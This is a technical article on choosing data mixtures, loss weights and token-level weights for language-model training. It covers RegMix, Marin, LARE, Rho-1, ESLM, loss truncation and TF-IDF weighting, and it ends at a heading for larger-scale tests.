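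The method relies on the assumption that mixtures rank the same for tiny models as for large ones. Liu and colleagues tested this by training 64 models with one billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each, using mixtures that were not used to fit the regression. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97 when the regression used decision trees and 0.88 when it was linear, so sources interact in ways that a fixed value per token from each source does not capture. The chosen mixture matched or beat DoReMi's with a tenth of the computation. Across the 64 models, loss on web pages predicted benchmark scores better than loss on any other source, including those with a better reputation, such as Wikipedia.

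None of these runs was long enough to show what happens when a source runs out and has to be repeated. Goyal and colleagues found with image–caption pairs that the best filter changes with the training budget, because the best pairs become less useful as they are repeated. A proxy trained on one billion tokens cannot measure this effect for a five-billion-token source that the final run would repeat twenty times. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by centering their random mixtures on the sources' actual sizes, so that small sources rarely got very large shares.

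The Marin project used the same approach to set the shares of its 200 combinations of topic and quality for its latest large run, which began in August 2026. As Held describes, the team first removed 2.13 trillion of its 25.25 trillion tokens as duplicates. It then sorted the documents into 40 topics using an embedding model, which maps texts with similar meanings to nearby points. The team set separate quality thresholds for code, prose and mathematics, since a single threshold could favour one kind of text. Finally, it fitted a regression to the benchmark scores of its just over 1,000 proxy runs.

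Marin's grid explicitly sets the mixture of topics, which quality filters change unintentionally. *Organize the Web* (2025) reports this side effect of filtering and shows that choosing the topic mixture deliberately further improves the results of existing selection methods. The shares in a finer grid are harder to estimate, though. Marin had about five proxy runs per share, compared with 30 in RegMix, so its estimates for individual groups are probably rougher.

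Developers also have to choose what the regression should predict, and loss on the training text would be a misleading target. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) notes that an earlier Marin model had a lower training loss partly because its mixture contained more code, which is easy to predict. RegMix's regression predicted loss on web pages and Marin's predicted benchmark scores, so each recommends shares suited to its own target.

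### Two updates with the same average

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, compare changing a source's share, which they call remixing, with changing its loss weight, which they call reweighting. Suppose that each update uses a batch of B examples, a fraction mᵢ of which come from source i. Let ĝᵢ be the average gradient of those examples and η the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, the two updates are

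$$\Delta\theta_{\text{remix}} = -\eta \sum_i m_i'\, \hat g_i^{(Bm_i')} \qquad\qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{reweight}} = -\eta \sum_i m_i w_i\, \hat g_i^{(Bm_i)}$$

The superscript is the number of examples behind each average. If the new share m′ᵢ equals mᵢwᵢ, both updates have the same expected value, because an average over more examples estimates the same gradient. But it estimates it more precisely. If vᵢ² is the variance of one example's gradient, source i contributes the following amounts to the variance of the update, leaving out the factor η²:

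$$\text{remix: } \frac{m_i' v_i^2}{B} \qquad\qquad \text{reweight: } \frac{m_i w_i^2 v_i^2}{B} = w_i \cdot \frac{m_i' v_i^2}{B}$$

Raising a source's weight to wᵢ gives its part of the update wᵢ times as much variance as raising its share to match would. For example, a batch of 128 text sequences with a 7:1 ratio of general knowledge to mathematics has 16 mathematical sequences. Doubling the relative weight of mathematics raises its part of the expected update from 12.5% to 22%. Remixing to the same proportion would take about 28 mathematical sequences. If all examples are equally noisy, the weighted update has only 9% more total variance than the remixed one. With a relative weight of 7, it has 2.3 times as much variance as the matching remix.

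Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training*, argue that a source's loss weight should reflect its reliability, while its sampling rate should be chosen to make the updates as precise as possible. In linear regression, where all sources follow the same true relationship but have different amounts of random error, the best loss weight is one over the variance of the error, so a source with 20 times the error variance should get a twentieth of the weight. The best number of examples from a source is proportional to its intended weight times the standard deviation of its gradients. If one source has twice the intended weight of another but half the gradient standard deviation, both need the same number of examples.

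In one of Salmani and colleagues' regression tests, the loss weights favoured the cleaner source, while the sampling rule drew more examples from the noisier one because its gradients varied more. They tested only regression and a small digit-recognition network, and the sampling rule did not help with the latter. Their reliability rule also detects only random error, so a source that keeps repeating the same misconception would have little variance and get a high weight.

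### Why separate learning rates can help

Even if remixing gives more precise updates, reweighting can have another advantage. Li and colleagues point out that a loss weight acts as a separate learning rate for each source, which changing each source's share of the data cannot provide. They prove a result about this for two linear regression tasks with separate inputs, so learning one does not affect the other.

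For each task, let V(p) be the lowest expected loss achievable with a fraction p of every batch and the best learning rate for that fraction. Li and colleagues show that V always falls as p rises, because more examples make each update more precise. With separate learning rates, the developer can reach V₁(p₁) and V₂(p₂) at the same time. Any other mixture gives one of the tasks fewer examples, so that task's loss must be higher, whatever the learning rate. Remixing therefore cannot match the reweighted model on both tasks.

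A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose that each task has 512 inputs and gets half of every batch of 128 examples for 20 steps, and that the loss curves 2.5 times as steeply for one task as for the other. Li and colleagues' equations then give the share of each task's initial loss that remains at the end:

| Setting | Steep task | Gentle task |
|---|---|---|
| Separate learning rates, each the best for its task | 9.5% | 9.5% |
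| One learning rate, the best for the steep task | 9.5% | 23% |
| One learning rate, a compromise | 11% | 18% |
| 32 steep and 96 gentle examples, each with its best rate | 30% | 3% |

Making the loss weight 2.5 times as high on the gentle task produces the first row. A single learning rate suited to the gentle task would make the steep task's loss grow more than tenfold.

The proof compares two adjustable learning rates with one, so it doesn't show that reweighting is better than remixing in general. It also leaves open whether a different mixture would suit a developer who cares more about one task than the other. Real sources also share most of a model's parameters.

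The effect of a loss weight also depends on the optimiser, and developers rarely use plain gradient descent. AdamW, a popular alternative, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient's typical size. If only mathematical text affected a parameter, doubling the weight of mathematics would double both the gradient and the estimate, so the step would barely change. AdamW would therefore cancel most of the effect of a constant weight in the situation the proof describes, if each task had its own parameters. Where sources share parameters, the weight still affects how much each source influences the step. Li and colleagues acknowledge that treating weights as learning rates is exact only for plain gradient descent.

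### Doubling the weight of mathematics

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens. Of these, 26.25 billion came from web pages, for general knowledge, and 3.75 billion from mathematics problems with worked solutions, a ratio of 7:1. They measured knowledge with MMLU and mathematics with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With equal loss weights, the model scored 31.40 on MMLU and 27.67 on GSM8K. When they doubled the relative weight of mathematics and kept the same training text in the same order, the scores rose to 32.27 and 38.59.

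Their other runs let us compare reweighting with remixing. The third column below shows mathematics' share of the total loss weight. It starts at 10% rather than 12.5% because the loss excluded the problem statements and the first 100 tokens after each document boundary.

| Knowledge to mathematics | Relative weight of mathematics | Mathematics in the weighted loss | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
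| 7:1 | 1 | 10% | 31.40 | 27.67 |
| 7:1 | 2 | 18% | 32.27 | 38.59 |
| 7:1 | 3 | 25% | 32.08 | 42.46 |
| 7:1 | 7 | 44% | 31.19 | 48.98 |
| 3:1 | 1 | 20% | 32.16 | 43.67 |
| 3:1 | 2 | 34% | 32.20 | 51.40 |
| 1:1 | 1 | 44% | 31.67 | 59.89 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that a weight of 2 improved both scores at 7:1 and at 3:1, so reweighting reached combinations of scores that their remixed runs did not. But in two rows, mathematics makes up almost exactly the same share of the loss, 44%, and the model that saw more mathematics scored 11 points higher on GSM8K, and slightly higher on MMLU, than the one trained with a weight of 7. With two other optimisers, the GSM8K gaps were 13 and 8 points. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) treats the two methods as equivalent in theory but also reports better results in practice from sampling, so it uses sampling in its experiments.

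Noisier updates may explain some of this gap, but the 1:1 model also trained on 15 billion tokens of mathematics instead of 3.75 billion. Raising the weight can make a model learn more from each problem without adding any new ones. The comparison is also slightly unfair to reweighting, because the weights took effect only after 20,000 of the 57,220 training steps. Still, a developer who has more good text and room for it in the training budget should probably add that text before raising the weight.

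The gain in mathematics from a weight of 2 is too large to be explained by the choice of questions in GSM8K, whose 1,319 questions give scores a standard error of about 1.3 points. The gain of 0.87 points on MMLU is only about twice that test's standard error of 0.4, and Li and colleagues picked the weight of 2 because it had the highest MMLU score of those they tried. They ran each setting only once, so they could not measure variation between random seeds. However, the same weight raised MMLU by 0.73 and 0.83 points with the other two optimisers, so chance is a less likely explanation.

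### Setting the weights from the running loss

Finding a good weight by trial takes a full training run for each candidate. Li and colleagues therefore propose a rule called LARE, which sets the weights during training. It keeps a running average ℓᵢ of the loss on each source and makes the weight proportional to one over its square root:

$$w_i = \frac{\ell_i^{-1/2}}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \ell_j^{-1/2}}$$

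Here πⱼ is source j's share of the tokens that count in the loss, and the denominator keeps the average weight at 1. Suppose knowledge makes up 90% of those tokens with a running loss of 2.5, and mathematics makes up 10% with a running loss of 0.4. Their inverse square roots are 0.632 and 1.581, and the denominator is 0.727. Knowledge then gets a weight of 0.87 and mathematics gets 2.17, which is 2.5 times as much.

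The square root comes from a simplified model, a classifier trained on data with a few wrong labels. Near the best solution, the typical size of the random error in the classifier's gradient grows with the square root of the loss. Dividing by that square root should therefore make the gradients from sources with different losses about equally noisy. In the 7:1 experiment, LARE's relative weight for mathematics settled at about 2.3. It scored 32.24 on MMLU and 39.80 on GSM8K, close to the best results from a fixed weight of 2.

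The longest test used 240 billion tokens, of which seven eighths were knowledge and the rest was split equally between mathematics and code. LARE improved all five scores:

| Test | Equal weights | LARE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 34.13 | 34.96 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.72 | 46.78 | 17.06 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 15.80 | 24.80 | 9.00 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 17.68 | 24.39 | 6.71 |
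| MBPP (programming) | 9.80 | 15.40 | 5.60 |

The average gain was 7.84 points, compared with 5.90 for the same mixture at 120 billion tokens. The longer run used 15 billion of the 17.2 billion mathematical tokens that Li and colleagues had collected. Doubling the share of mathematics would have meant repeating text, and a loss weight is most useful in situations like this.

Li and colleagues did not compare LARE with a different mixture at that length, but at 30 billion tokens they trained a model with equal loss weights on a mixture with twice as much mathematics and code. It scored 31.81 on MMLU, 28.73 on GSM8K and 7.40 on MBPP, while LARE with the original mixture scored 31.73, 27.22 and 7.40. Much of LARE's gain may therefore come from correcting a mixture with too little mathematics and code for these tests.

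LARE doesn't account for whether a source already has enough weight. With equal amounts of knowledge and mathematics, it still gave mathematics more weight, up to 68% of the weighted loss in one run. MMLU scores fell by 0.5 to 0.9 points with all three optimisers. With AdamW at 7:1, a fixed weight of 3 beat LARE on both tests, and a fixed weight of 7 gave much higher GSM8K scores than LARE with every optimiser. LARE finds a reasonable weight with little compute, but a developer with a specific target could find a better one.

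LARE could also do harm on uncurated data, because it gives more weight to sources with a low loss, whereas DoReMi gives more to those with a high excess loss. Worked solutions have a low loss because each step largely follows from the ones before, but menus, templates and repeated advertisements have a low loss too. A source of boilerplate with a loss of 0.1 would get five times the weight of ordinary prose with a loss of 2.5. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by removing duplicates from their mathematics and code and taking the rest from a filtered web corpus.

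The gains also depended on scale. A model with 124 million parameters scored slightly lower on GSM8K with LARE, though both scores were under 3%. One with 350 million gained 1.9 points, and one with 774 million gained 7.4. The larger models also trained on more tokens, so their size may not be the cause. On held-out text, LARE lowered the loss on mathematics by 6% to 7% but raised the loss on knowledge by less than half a percent.

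### Showing the best data last

Shares and weights can also change during a run. A developer who trains on web pages first and mathematics later gives mathematics zero weight at the start and a high weight at the end. The average weight on mathematics can be the same as in a constant mixture, but the model may retain text from late in the run better.

Li and colleagues tested this with the same 26.25 billion tokens of knowledge and 3.75 billion of mathematics. They showed one source and then the other, in both orders, and compared the results with constant mixtures. Each cell gives the MMLU score and then the GSM8K score:

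| Optimiser | Mathematics last | Mathematics first | Mixed, equal weights | Mixed, mathematics weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 30.57 / 18.35 | 32.28 / 0.83 | 31.30 / 21.91 | 32.03 / 31.24 |
| Muon | 29.45 / 36.62 | 31.78 / 0.76 | 31.40 / 27.67 | 32.27 / 38.59 |
| ActGD | 30.97 / 11.45 | 31.95 / 0.61 | 31.82 / 28.58 | 32.65 / 34.19 |

Models that saw mathematics first lost nearly all of their mathematical ability. With Muon, the GSM8K score fell from 18.5 before the switch to 0.76 at the end. Showing mathematics last preserved much more of that ability, but it beat the equally weighted mixture only with Muon and reduced MMLU scores with every optimiser. A late stage that kept some web pages would probably cause less forgetting than this complete switch.

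Little or no later training can overwrite what a model learns from the last text it sees. The lower learning rate partly offsets this advantage because late text changes the parameters less. In these runs, the learning rate had fallen to roughly a tenth of its peak by the time mathematics began. According to Dial, Marin's 535-billion-parameter model used a learning rate that rose for the first 1% of training and then fell linearly to 5% of its peak. The last tenth of the tokens therefore accounted for only about 2% of the learning rate summed over the run.

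Late stages also let developers use data that did not exist when the run began. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a plan to train the model for about three months on 18 trillion tokens, including scientific text, code and records of AI agents at work. Dial reports that the team changed the mixture twice before the run ended in November. For an earlier model with 8 billion parameters, Marin's developers added newly released datasets in a final stage that ran from 11.1 to 12.75 trillion tokens. They chose the late mixture partly with short side experiments, which take much less compute than repeating the whole run. But they did not plan the stages in advance and changed the training as deadlines moved and new data appeared, so the finished model can't be used to determine how much the timing itself contributed.

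## Does it help to weight single tokens within a document?

Loss weights and sampling rates for whole sources treat every token on a page alike, but even good pages contain text that developers don't want a model to learn. OpenWebMath, a filtered corpus of mathematical web text, includes forum pages where a clear algebra solution appears among usernames, join dates, vote counts and advertisements for exam courses. A document filter must keep or discard the whole page. With token weights, a developer can train the model to predict the solution but not the advertisements.

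In 2024, Lin and colleagues introduced Rho-1, which trains models on selected tokens instead of weighting all tokens equally, and their models became much better at mathematics. Most of that gain probably came from the small curated dataset they used to select the tokens. Methods that select tokens without such a dataset have produced much smaller gains.

### Four patterns of loss

Lin and colleagues started with TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it further on 15 billion tokens from OpenWebMath. After every billion tokens, they measured its loss on each of about 320,000 held-out tokens. They fitted a straight line to each token's series of losses and sorted the tokens into four groups:

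| Pattern | Change along the line | Final loss | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low throughout | 0.2 or less | At or below average | 51% |
| Falling | Down by more than 0.2 | Any | 26% |
| Rising | Up by more than 0.2 | Any | 12% |
| High throughout | 0.2 or less | Above average | 11% |

The average loss fell smoothly even though only about a quarter of the tokens improved noticeably. Lin and colleagues describe the first group as already learned, which overstates the case because a token only needs a steady, below-average loss to be included. They think the last group is hard because the text itself is unpredictable. They also looked at tokens whose loss kept fluctuating. Most came from gibberish, timetables, bibliographies and similar text, but some were ordinary conjunctions, word endings and punctuation marks.

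Even with equal weights, the easiest tokens have little influence, while hard tokens cause large updates. Some hard tokens are facts or reasoning steps that the model has yet to learn, and others are noise that it can never predict. Loss alone does not distinguish the two.

### Excess loss

Rho-1 uses a second model to tell them apart:

1. Train a reference model on a small, curated dataset.
2. Use it to compute the loss on every token of the large corpus.
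3. In each batch, rank the tokens by excess loss, and train only on those with the highest values.

DoReMi averages this gap between the two models' losses over a whole source, while Rho-1 computes it for each token i:

$$\Delta_i = -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

If the developer keeps a fraction k of the N tokens, the training loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{kN}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

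Lin and colleagues kept 60% of tokens for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and 70% for the 7-billion-parameter model. At 60%, each selected token has a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the others have a weight of 0. The model still reads the unselected tokens as context.

Five invented tokens show how the ranking works:

| Token | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
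| Easy word: "States" after "United" | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Learnable fact: "Lagrange" after "The four-square theorem was proved by" | 7.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Random ID: the next three digits of an order number | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Typo: "teh" instead of "the" | 6.0 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| Formula step: "144" after "12 × 12 =" | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

With 60% selection, the model trains on "Lagrange", "144" and "States". The order number is as hard for the reference model as for the current one, because no model can do better than guess among 1,000 possibilities, which gives a loss of log 1,000, or 6.9. The reference model, trained on careful text, gives the typo an even lower probability than the current model does. The easy word "States" ranks third, only 0.02 ahead of the order number, so a tiny change in either model's predictions would reverse them. When fewer than 60% of tokens are worth learning,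 a fixed share forces the developer to train on some that are already easy or can't be predicted.

A token's excess loss equals the logarithm of p_ref/p_θ, the ratio of its probability under the reference model to its probability under the current model. For "144", the excess loss of 1.7 means that the reference model gives it e^1.7, or about 5.5, times the probability that the current model does. If the current model fits the corpus and the reference model fits the target distribution, this ratio is the token's importance weight. Rho-1 gives every selected token the same weight, which avoids the extreme values that make importance weights unstable.

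Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is identical to the one in RHO-LOSS, a method that Mindermann and colleagues published in 2022 for selecting whole training examples. RHO-LOSS trains its reference model on a random held-out sample, so the score reflects only what a model can learn from data of the same kind. When the reference model is trained on curated data instead, the score also reflects what the developer wants the model to learn.

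### The gains in mathematics and general ability

Lin and colleagues applied Rho-1 to TinyLlama and to Mistral 7B, a stronger open model. For each, they compared ordinary training on 15 billion OpenWebMath tokens with Rho-1 training on the same corpus:

| Test | TinyLlama, equal weights | TinyLlama, Rho-1 | Mistral, equal weights | Mistral, Rho-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.4 | 29.8 | 42.9 | 66.9 |
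| MATH | 2.4 | 14.0 | 22.2 | 31.0 |
| Science and mathematics questions from MMLU | 23.0 | 24.7 | 52.6 | 54.6 |
| Average of nine tests | 21.6 | 38.1 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

The average gain was 16.5 points for the smaller model and 10.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K and MATH, Rho-1 also reached the accuracy of ordinary training five to ten times as fast. The gains were largest on problems that require a worked solution and small on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

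In a broader test, Lin and colleagues trained TinyLlama on another 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, in a ratio of 6:3:1. Rho-1 beat ordinary training by an average of 6.8 points across 15 benchmarks, and by more than 10 points on code and mathematics. They trained the reference model on 1.9 billion tokens that included OpenHermes 2.5, an instruction collection that also supplied positive examples for DCLM's quality classifier. In both cases, the choice of good examples determines which text gets weight.

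Results from fine-tuning are mixed. *ssToken* (2025) describes substantial gains from reference-based selection. But when *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, Rho-1 scored 14.7 on MATH, compared with 16.7 for training on every token. Rho-1 did preserve the model's general abilities better.

### How much of the gain comes from the curated data?

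For mathematics, the reference model was trained for three passes over half a billion tokens of curated data, some selected by people and some written by GPT models. In the main experiments, the reference model and the model in training started from the same parameters, so a token's excess loss at the first step was exactly how much training on the curated data had lowered the loss on that token. The token selection therefore brought information about the curated data into the training run, even though the run did not include that data.

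Lin and colleagues ran an experiment without curated data, which helps to estimate how much that data mattered. They trained TinyLlama's reference model on OpenWebMath itself, then kept the tokens on which this model had a low loss or a low entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is before it sees the next token. The average on six tests rose from 21.5 with equal weights to 23.9 when tokens were selected by loss and 23.0 when they were selected by entropy. Keeping only the 60% of tokens with both low loss and low entropy raised it to 24.8.

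With the curated reference model, the average on the same six tests rose from 21.5 to 44.1. The best gain without curated data, 3.3 points, is about 15% of that 22.6-point gain. The comparison is inexact because the two experiments also scored tokens differently, but it suggests that removing noisy tokens explains only a small part of Rho-1's success and that most of the gain comes from steering the model towards text like the curated set. When Lin and colleagues kept only half of the tokens without using curated data, the average fell to 20.7 with the loss score and 19.8 with the entropy score, both worse than equal weighting.

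Lin and colleagues' fine-tuning results are a second clue. They fine-tuned all four models on the same 69,000 worked solutions, some written by GPT-4, and let the models use software tools. Rho-1's lead on GSM8K shrank from 23.4 points to 8.0 for TinyLlama and from 24.0 to 3.8 for Mistral. Tool use makes these scores hard to compare directly with the earlier ones. Still, the smaller leads are what we would expect if the ordinary models had mainly lacked exposure to clear worked solutions, which fine-tuning then supplied.

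The main comparison has no run that adds the curated tokens to OpenWebMath, so it can't show whether scoring tokens is the best way to use them. Scoring may be a good way, because a reference model can find similar material in a larger corpus. Filling a 15-billion-token run with half a billion curated tokens would take 30 passes, and repeated text loses most of its value long before that. But equal weighting of the web corpus alone is a weak baseline, so a developer should compare Rho-1 with other uses of the same curated data, such as upsampling it or training a quality classifier on it.

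### Selecting tokens without curated data

Bal and colleagues tested ESLM, a method that needs no reference model. It scores text by the current model's loss or entropy and drops the easiest part in two stages. First, it runs each sequence through only the first layer or first few layers of the network and drops the sequences with the lowest average scores. It then runs the remaining sequences through the full network and drops the lowest-scoring tokens from the loss. Bal and colleagues tried dropping 5%, 10% or 20% at each stage. Dropping 10% at each stage leaves 81% of the tokens for training.

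They borrow two terms from finance to describe the rule. The value at risk at level α is the threshold that only a fraction 1 − α of the losses exceed. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss above that threshold:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) = \min_\tau \left\{ \tau + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell-\tau)\big] \right\}$$

The average loss over the five invented tokens is 4.4. With α = 0.4, only the three hardest tokens remain, and their average loss is 6.7. Ordinary training minimises the average over all five tokens, while the loss version of ESLM minimises the average over those three and so concentrates on the worst part of the distribution.

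Bal and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on a corpus of 6 billion tokens. For the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, they measured how much computation each method needed to reach the same loss on held-out text:

| Method | Computation compared with equal weights |
|---|---|
| ESLM, both stages | −16% |
| ESLM, dropping sequences only | −15% |
| ESLM, dropping tokens only | −2% |
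| Dropping the lowest-scoring 10% of tokens by a fixed score | −2% |
| Rho-1 | +12% |
| Dropping tokens at random | +298% |

Nearly all of ESLM's saving came from dropping whole sequences. Selecting tokens saved 2% on its own and added one percentage point when combined with sequence dropping, which is about what one would expect from removing easy tokens.

Rho-1's poor result is weaker evidence against the method than it appears. Bal and colleagues used an ordinary GPT-2 model, trained on the same corpus, as the reference model, so its scores contained no information about better text. That information appears to produce most of Rho-1's gain. Bal and colleagues also counted the computation for running the reference model on every batch. A forward pass takes about a third as much computation as a full training step, so without counting the reference model's passes, Rho-1 would probably have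 needed somewhat less computation than equal weighting.

The result for random selection is hard to explain. Masking a random tenth of the tokens leaves the average update unchanged and makes each update only slightly noisier, roughly as if the batch were a tenth smaller. That should not cause a fourfold increase. Bal and colleagues do not state what share of tokens the random method dropped, so the figure is weak evidence about the value of choosing tokens well.

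The methods barely differed on benchmarks. For 774-million-parameter models trained on an even mixture of sources, the average score was 43.8 with equal token weights, 43.6 and 43.8 for the two versions of ESLM, and 44.0 for Rho-1. These differences are well within the error of the individual tests.

Selection also made training slower. The 124-million-parameter model reached the target loss in 5.3 hours with equal weights, 9.9 to 11.7 hours with ESLM and 17.9 hours with Rho-1. *Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (2026) explains why masking tokens saves little time. The network must still process the full sequence, because later tokens depend on earlier ones. To compute the updates, standard software also works backwards through every layer for the whole sequence, including the masked positions. Dropping a whole sequence avoids both steps. Token counts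 can therefore exaggerate the efficiency of token selection. Lin and colleagues report that their Mistral model trained on 10.5 billion tokens, but it had to process all 15 billion.

### Are hard tokens noise or lessons?

ESLM keeps the text with the highest loss, while an earlier method, loss truncation, discards it. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) studied models that write headlines for news articles. Kang and Hashimoto checked 300 headlines from the training data by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text the model was given. One headline about a Microsoft product ended with "Thursday", but the article's opening mentioned no day. A model can lower its loss on such a headline only by learning to add days that its input doesn't mention.

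The headlines with unsupported facts had an average loss of 34.3, summed over their tokens, compared with 20.5 for headlines that the text supported. Of the headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% contained unsupported facts. Kang and Hashimoto therefore removed the examples with the highest losses, a method they call loss truncation. They first trained on all the data, because losses early in training are a poor guide to quality and a model can learn grammar even from a bad headline. They then estimated a cutoff from the last 10,000 examples and gave every example above it a weight of zero. People rated the resulting headlines as more factually accurate than those from the other methods tested, and about as accurate as the human-written ones.

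The theoretical argument concerns how heavily the ordinary loss penalises a missing example. Suppose a model reproduces 90% of the human headlines perfectly and gives the other 10%, which are invalid, a probability of zero. Its average loss is infinite. But its output is hard to tell apart from the human headlines. The total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common, is only 0.1. For a discarded fraction c, Kang and Hashimoto proved that

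$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_c \,\|\, q) + 2c + c^2$$

where p is the distribution of human headlines, q is the model's and p_c is what remains of p after truncation. In the example, the KL term is zero and c is 0.1, so the bound on the distance is √0.21, or 0.46. That is well above the true value, but it is finite, so a low loss on the remaining 90% still guarantees something about the quality of the output.

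Applying each rule to the five invented tokens, and keeping three of them, shows how much the rules disagree:

| Rule | Keeps | Drops |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the highest losses | "States", "144", "teh" | "Lagrange", order number |
| Keep the highest losses | "Lagrange", order number, "teh" | "States", "144" |
| Keep the highest excess losses | "States", "144", "Lagrange" | Order number, "teh" |

Both rules that use only the current model's loss treat "Lagrange" and the order number alike. In practice, the rules are applied more mildly than in this example. Loss truncation removes whole headlines rather than tokens, and ESLM usually drops only about the easiest tenth of tokens, which here would mean only "States". The entropy version of ESLM would treat the typo differently. If the model gave "the" a very high probability, its entropy was low at that point, so "teh" would be among the first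 tokens dropped despite its high loss. The order number would stay because every continuation is equally likely, which makes the entropy high.

Noise reduces the benefit of keeping hard tokens. Bal and colleagues replaced 5% or 10% of the target tokens with random ones. ESLM still beat equal weighting, but saved only 5.4% and 5.8% of the computation, compared with 16% on clean data. Random targets nearly always have a high loss, so dropping the easiest tenth of the tokens leaves them in and raises their share from 10% to about 11%.

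The two methods probably disagree because they suit different situations. In a summarisation dataset where a third of the answers contain unsupported facts, a high loss late in training is a good sign of a bad example. In a filtered web corpus early in pretraining, most hard tokens are ones the model has not learned yet. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) supports the second point with more than 110 training runs on up to 300 billion tokens, using models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss on individual tokens tended to drop along curves of similar shape, but at very different times. Some of the 11% of tokens that stayed hard in Lin and colleagues' 15-billion-token run might therefore become easier in a longer run or for a larger model.

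This suggests keeping hard tokens early in training and being more willing to drop them later. Bal and colleagues' adaptive version of ESLM does the reverse, starting with almost all tokens and gradually concentrating on the hardest ones. It saved 16.5% of the computation, almost the same as the fixed version, so their experiments do not settle which schedule is better.

### Weights from word counts

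All of these methods run a model to score each token. Li and colleagues use only word counts, with a formula called TF-IDF that search engines have long used to find a document's distinctive words. For each token, they compute

$$w_i' = \mathrm{tf}_i \left[\log\frac{1+N}{1+\mathrm{df}_i} + 1\right]$$

where tf is the number of times the token appears in its own sequence, N is the number of recent sequences in memory, and df is the number of those that contain the token. They then divide the weights by their average. No token gets a weight of zero.

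With 128 sequences in memory, as in their memorisation tests, the term in brackets is 1 for a token found in every sequence and 5.2 for a token found in only one. If "relativity" appears four times in one passage and in no other sequence, its weight before rescaling is 20.7. But the formula does not always favour distinctive words. If "the" appears ten times, its weight is 10, about twice that of a rare name that appears once. Word counts also can't be used to distinguish a useful rare name from a random order number.

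Li and colleagues mainly aimed to reduce memorisation rather than improve quality. They mixed 100 Wikipedia passages, repeated ten times each, into 20,000 other sequences and fine-tuned five models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. They then prompted each model with the opening of a repeated passage and measured the longest stretch it copied. When they trained only small matrices added to the models, TF-IDF weights shortened these stretches by 14% on average. When they trained all the parameters of TinyLlama, the weights reduced the average stretch from 8.3 tokens to 3.5 and the longest from 128 to 18.

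The models did about as well as before on summarisation and question answering. The largest drop was 1.4 percentage points, in exact answers. Each training step took less than 3% longer, so TF-IDF weighting can reduce copying during fine-tuning with little extra computation. Li and colleagues did not test it on models trained from scratch, and they warn that giving less weight to words such as "the" and "and" could slow the learning of grammar.

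### Weights for tokens that depend on distant text

Helm and colleagues had a more specific goal. They wanted models to make better use of text that appeared thousands of tokens earlier. They computed each token's loss twice, once with a long context and once with a short one, and used the absolute difference as its score:

$$s_i = \left|\log p_{\text{short}}(x_i) - \log p_{\text{long}}(x_i)\right|$$

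In the phrase from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the first token of "Melquíades" has a loss of 4.84 with the short context and 3.76 with the long one, which contains an earlier mention of the name, so it scores 1.08, the highest in the phrase. The word "one" is hard to predict with either context, with losses of 4.40 and 4.54, so it scores only 0.14. The last token of the name is easy to predict with both and scores almost nothing.

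Helm and colleagues turned these scores into weights in two ways. The sparse method trains only on the highest-scoring tokens. The dense method rescales the scores to an average of 1 and mixes them with equal weights:

$$w_i = \lambda + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{s_i}{\bar{s}}$$

Here s̄ is the average score. With λ = 0.75, as in the main experiments, and s̄ computed over this phrase alone, the first token of the name gets a weight of about 1.6 and "one" gets about 0.85.

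They used both methods to extend the context of Llama 3 8B from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000, training on long books. The scoring model was either the original Llama 3, kept fixed, or the model in training with its context cut short. LongBench and RULER test the use of long texts, while MMLU's questions are short:

| Weights | MMLU | LongBench | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63.4 | 44.4 | 89.9 |
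| Sparse, fixed scorer, 40% of tokens | 63.7 | 45.1 | 90.4 |
| Sparse, model scores itself, 20% of tokens | 60.2 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Dense, fixed scorer | 63.1 | 43.9 | 90.3 |
| Dense, model scores itself | 62.9 | 45.1 | 90.1 |

The gains are small, but the method that trained on only a fifth of the tokens had the best LongBench score. It also lost three points on MMLU. The long and short contexts are identical for the first 8,000 tokens of each sequence, so those tokens all score zero and the model never trains on them. Its short-context abilities declined as a result. Similarly, in Rho-1, the loss on unselected tokens rose significantly as the model concentrated on mathematics. Selecting tokens improves what the score measures but often weakens other abilities.

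### Tests at larger scale

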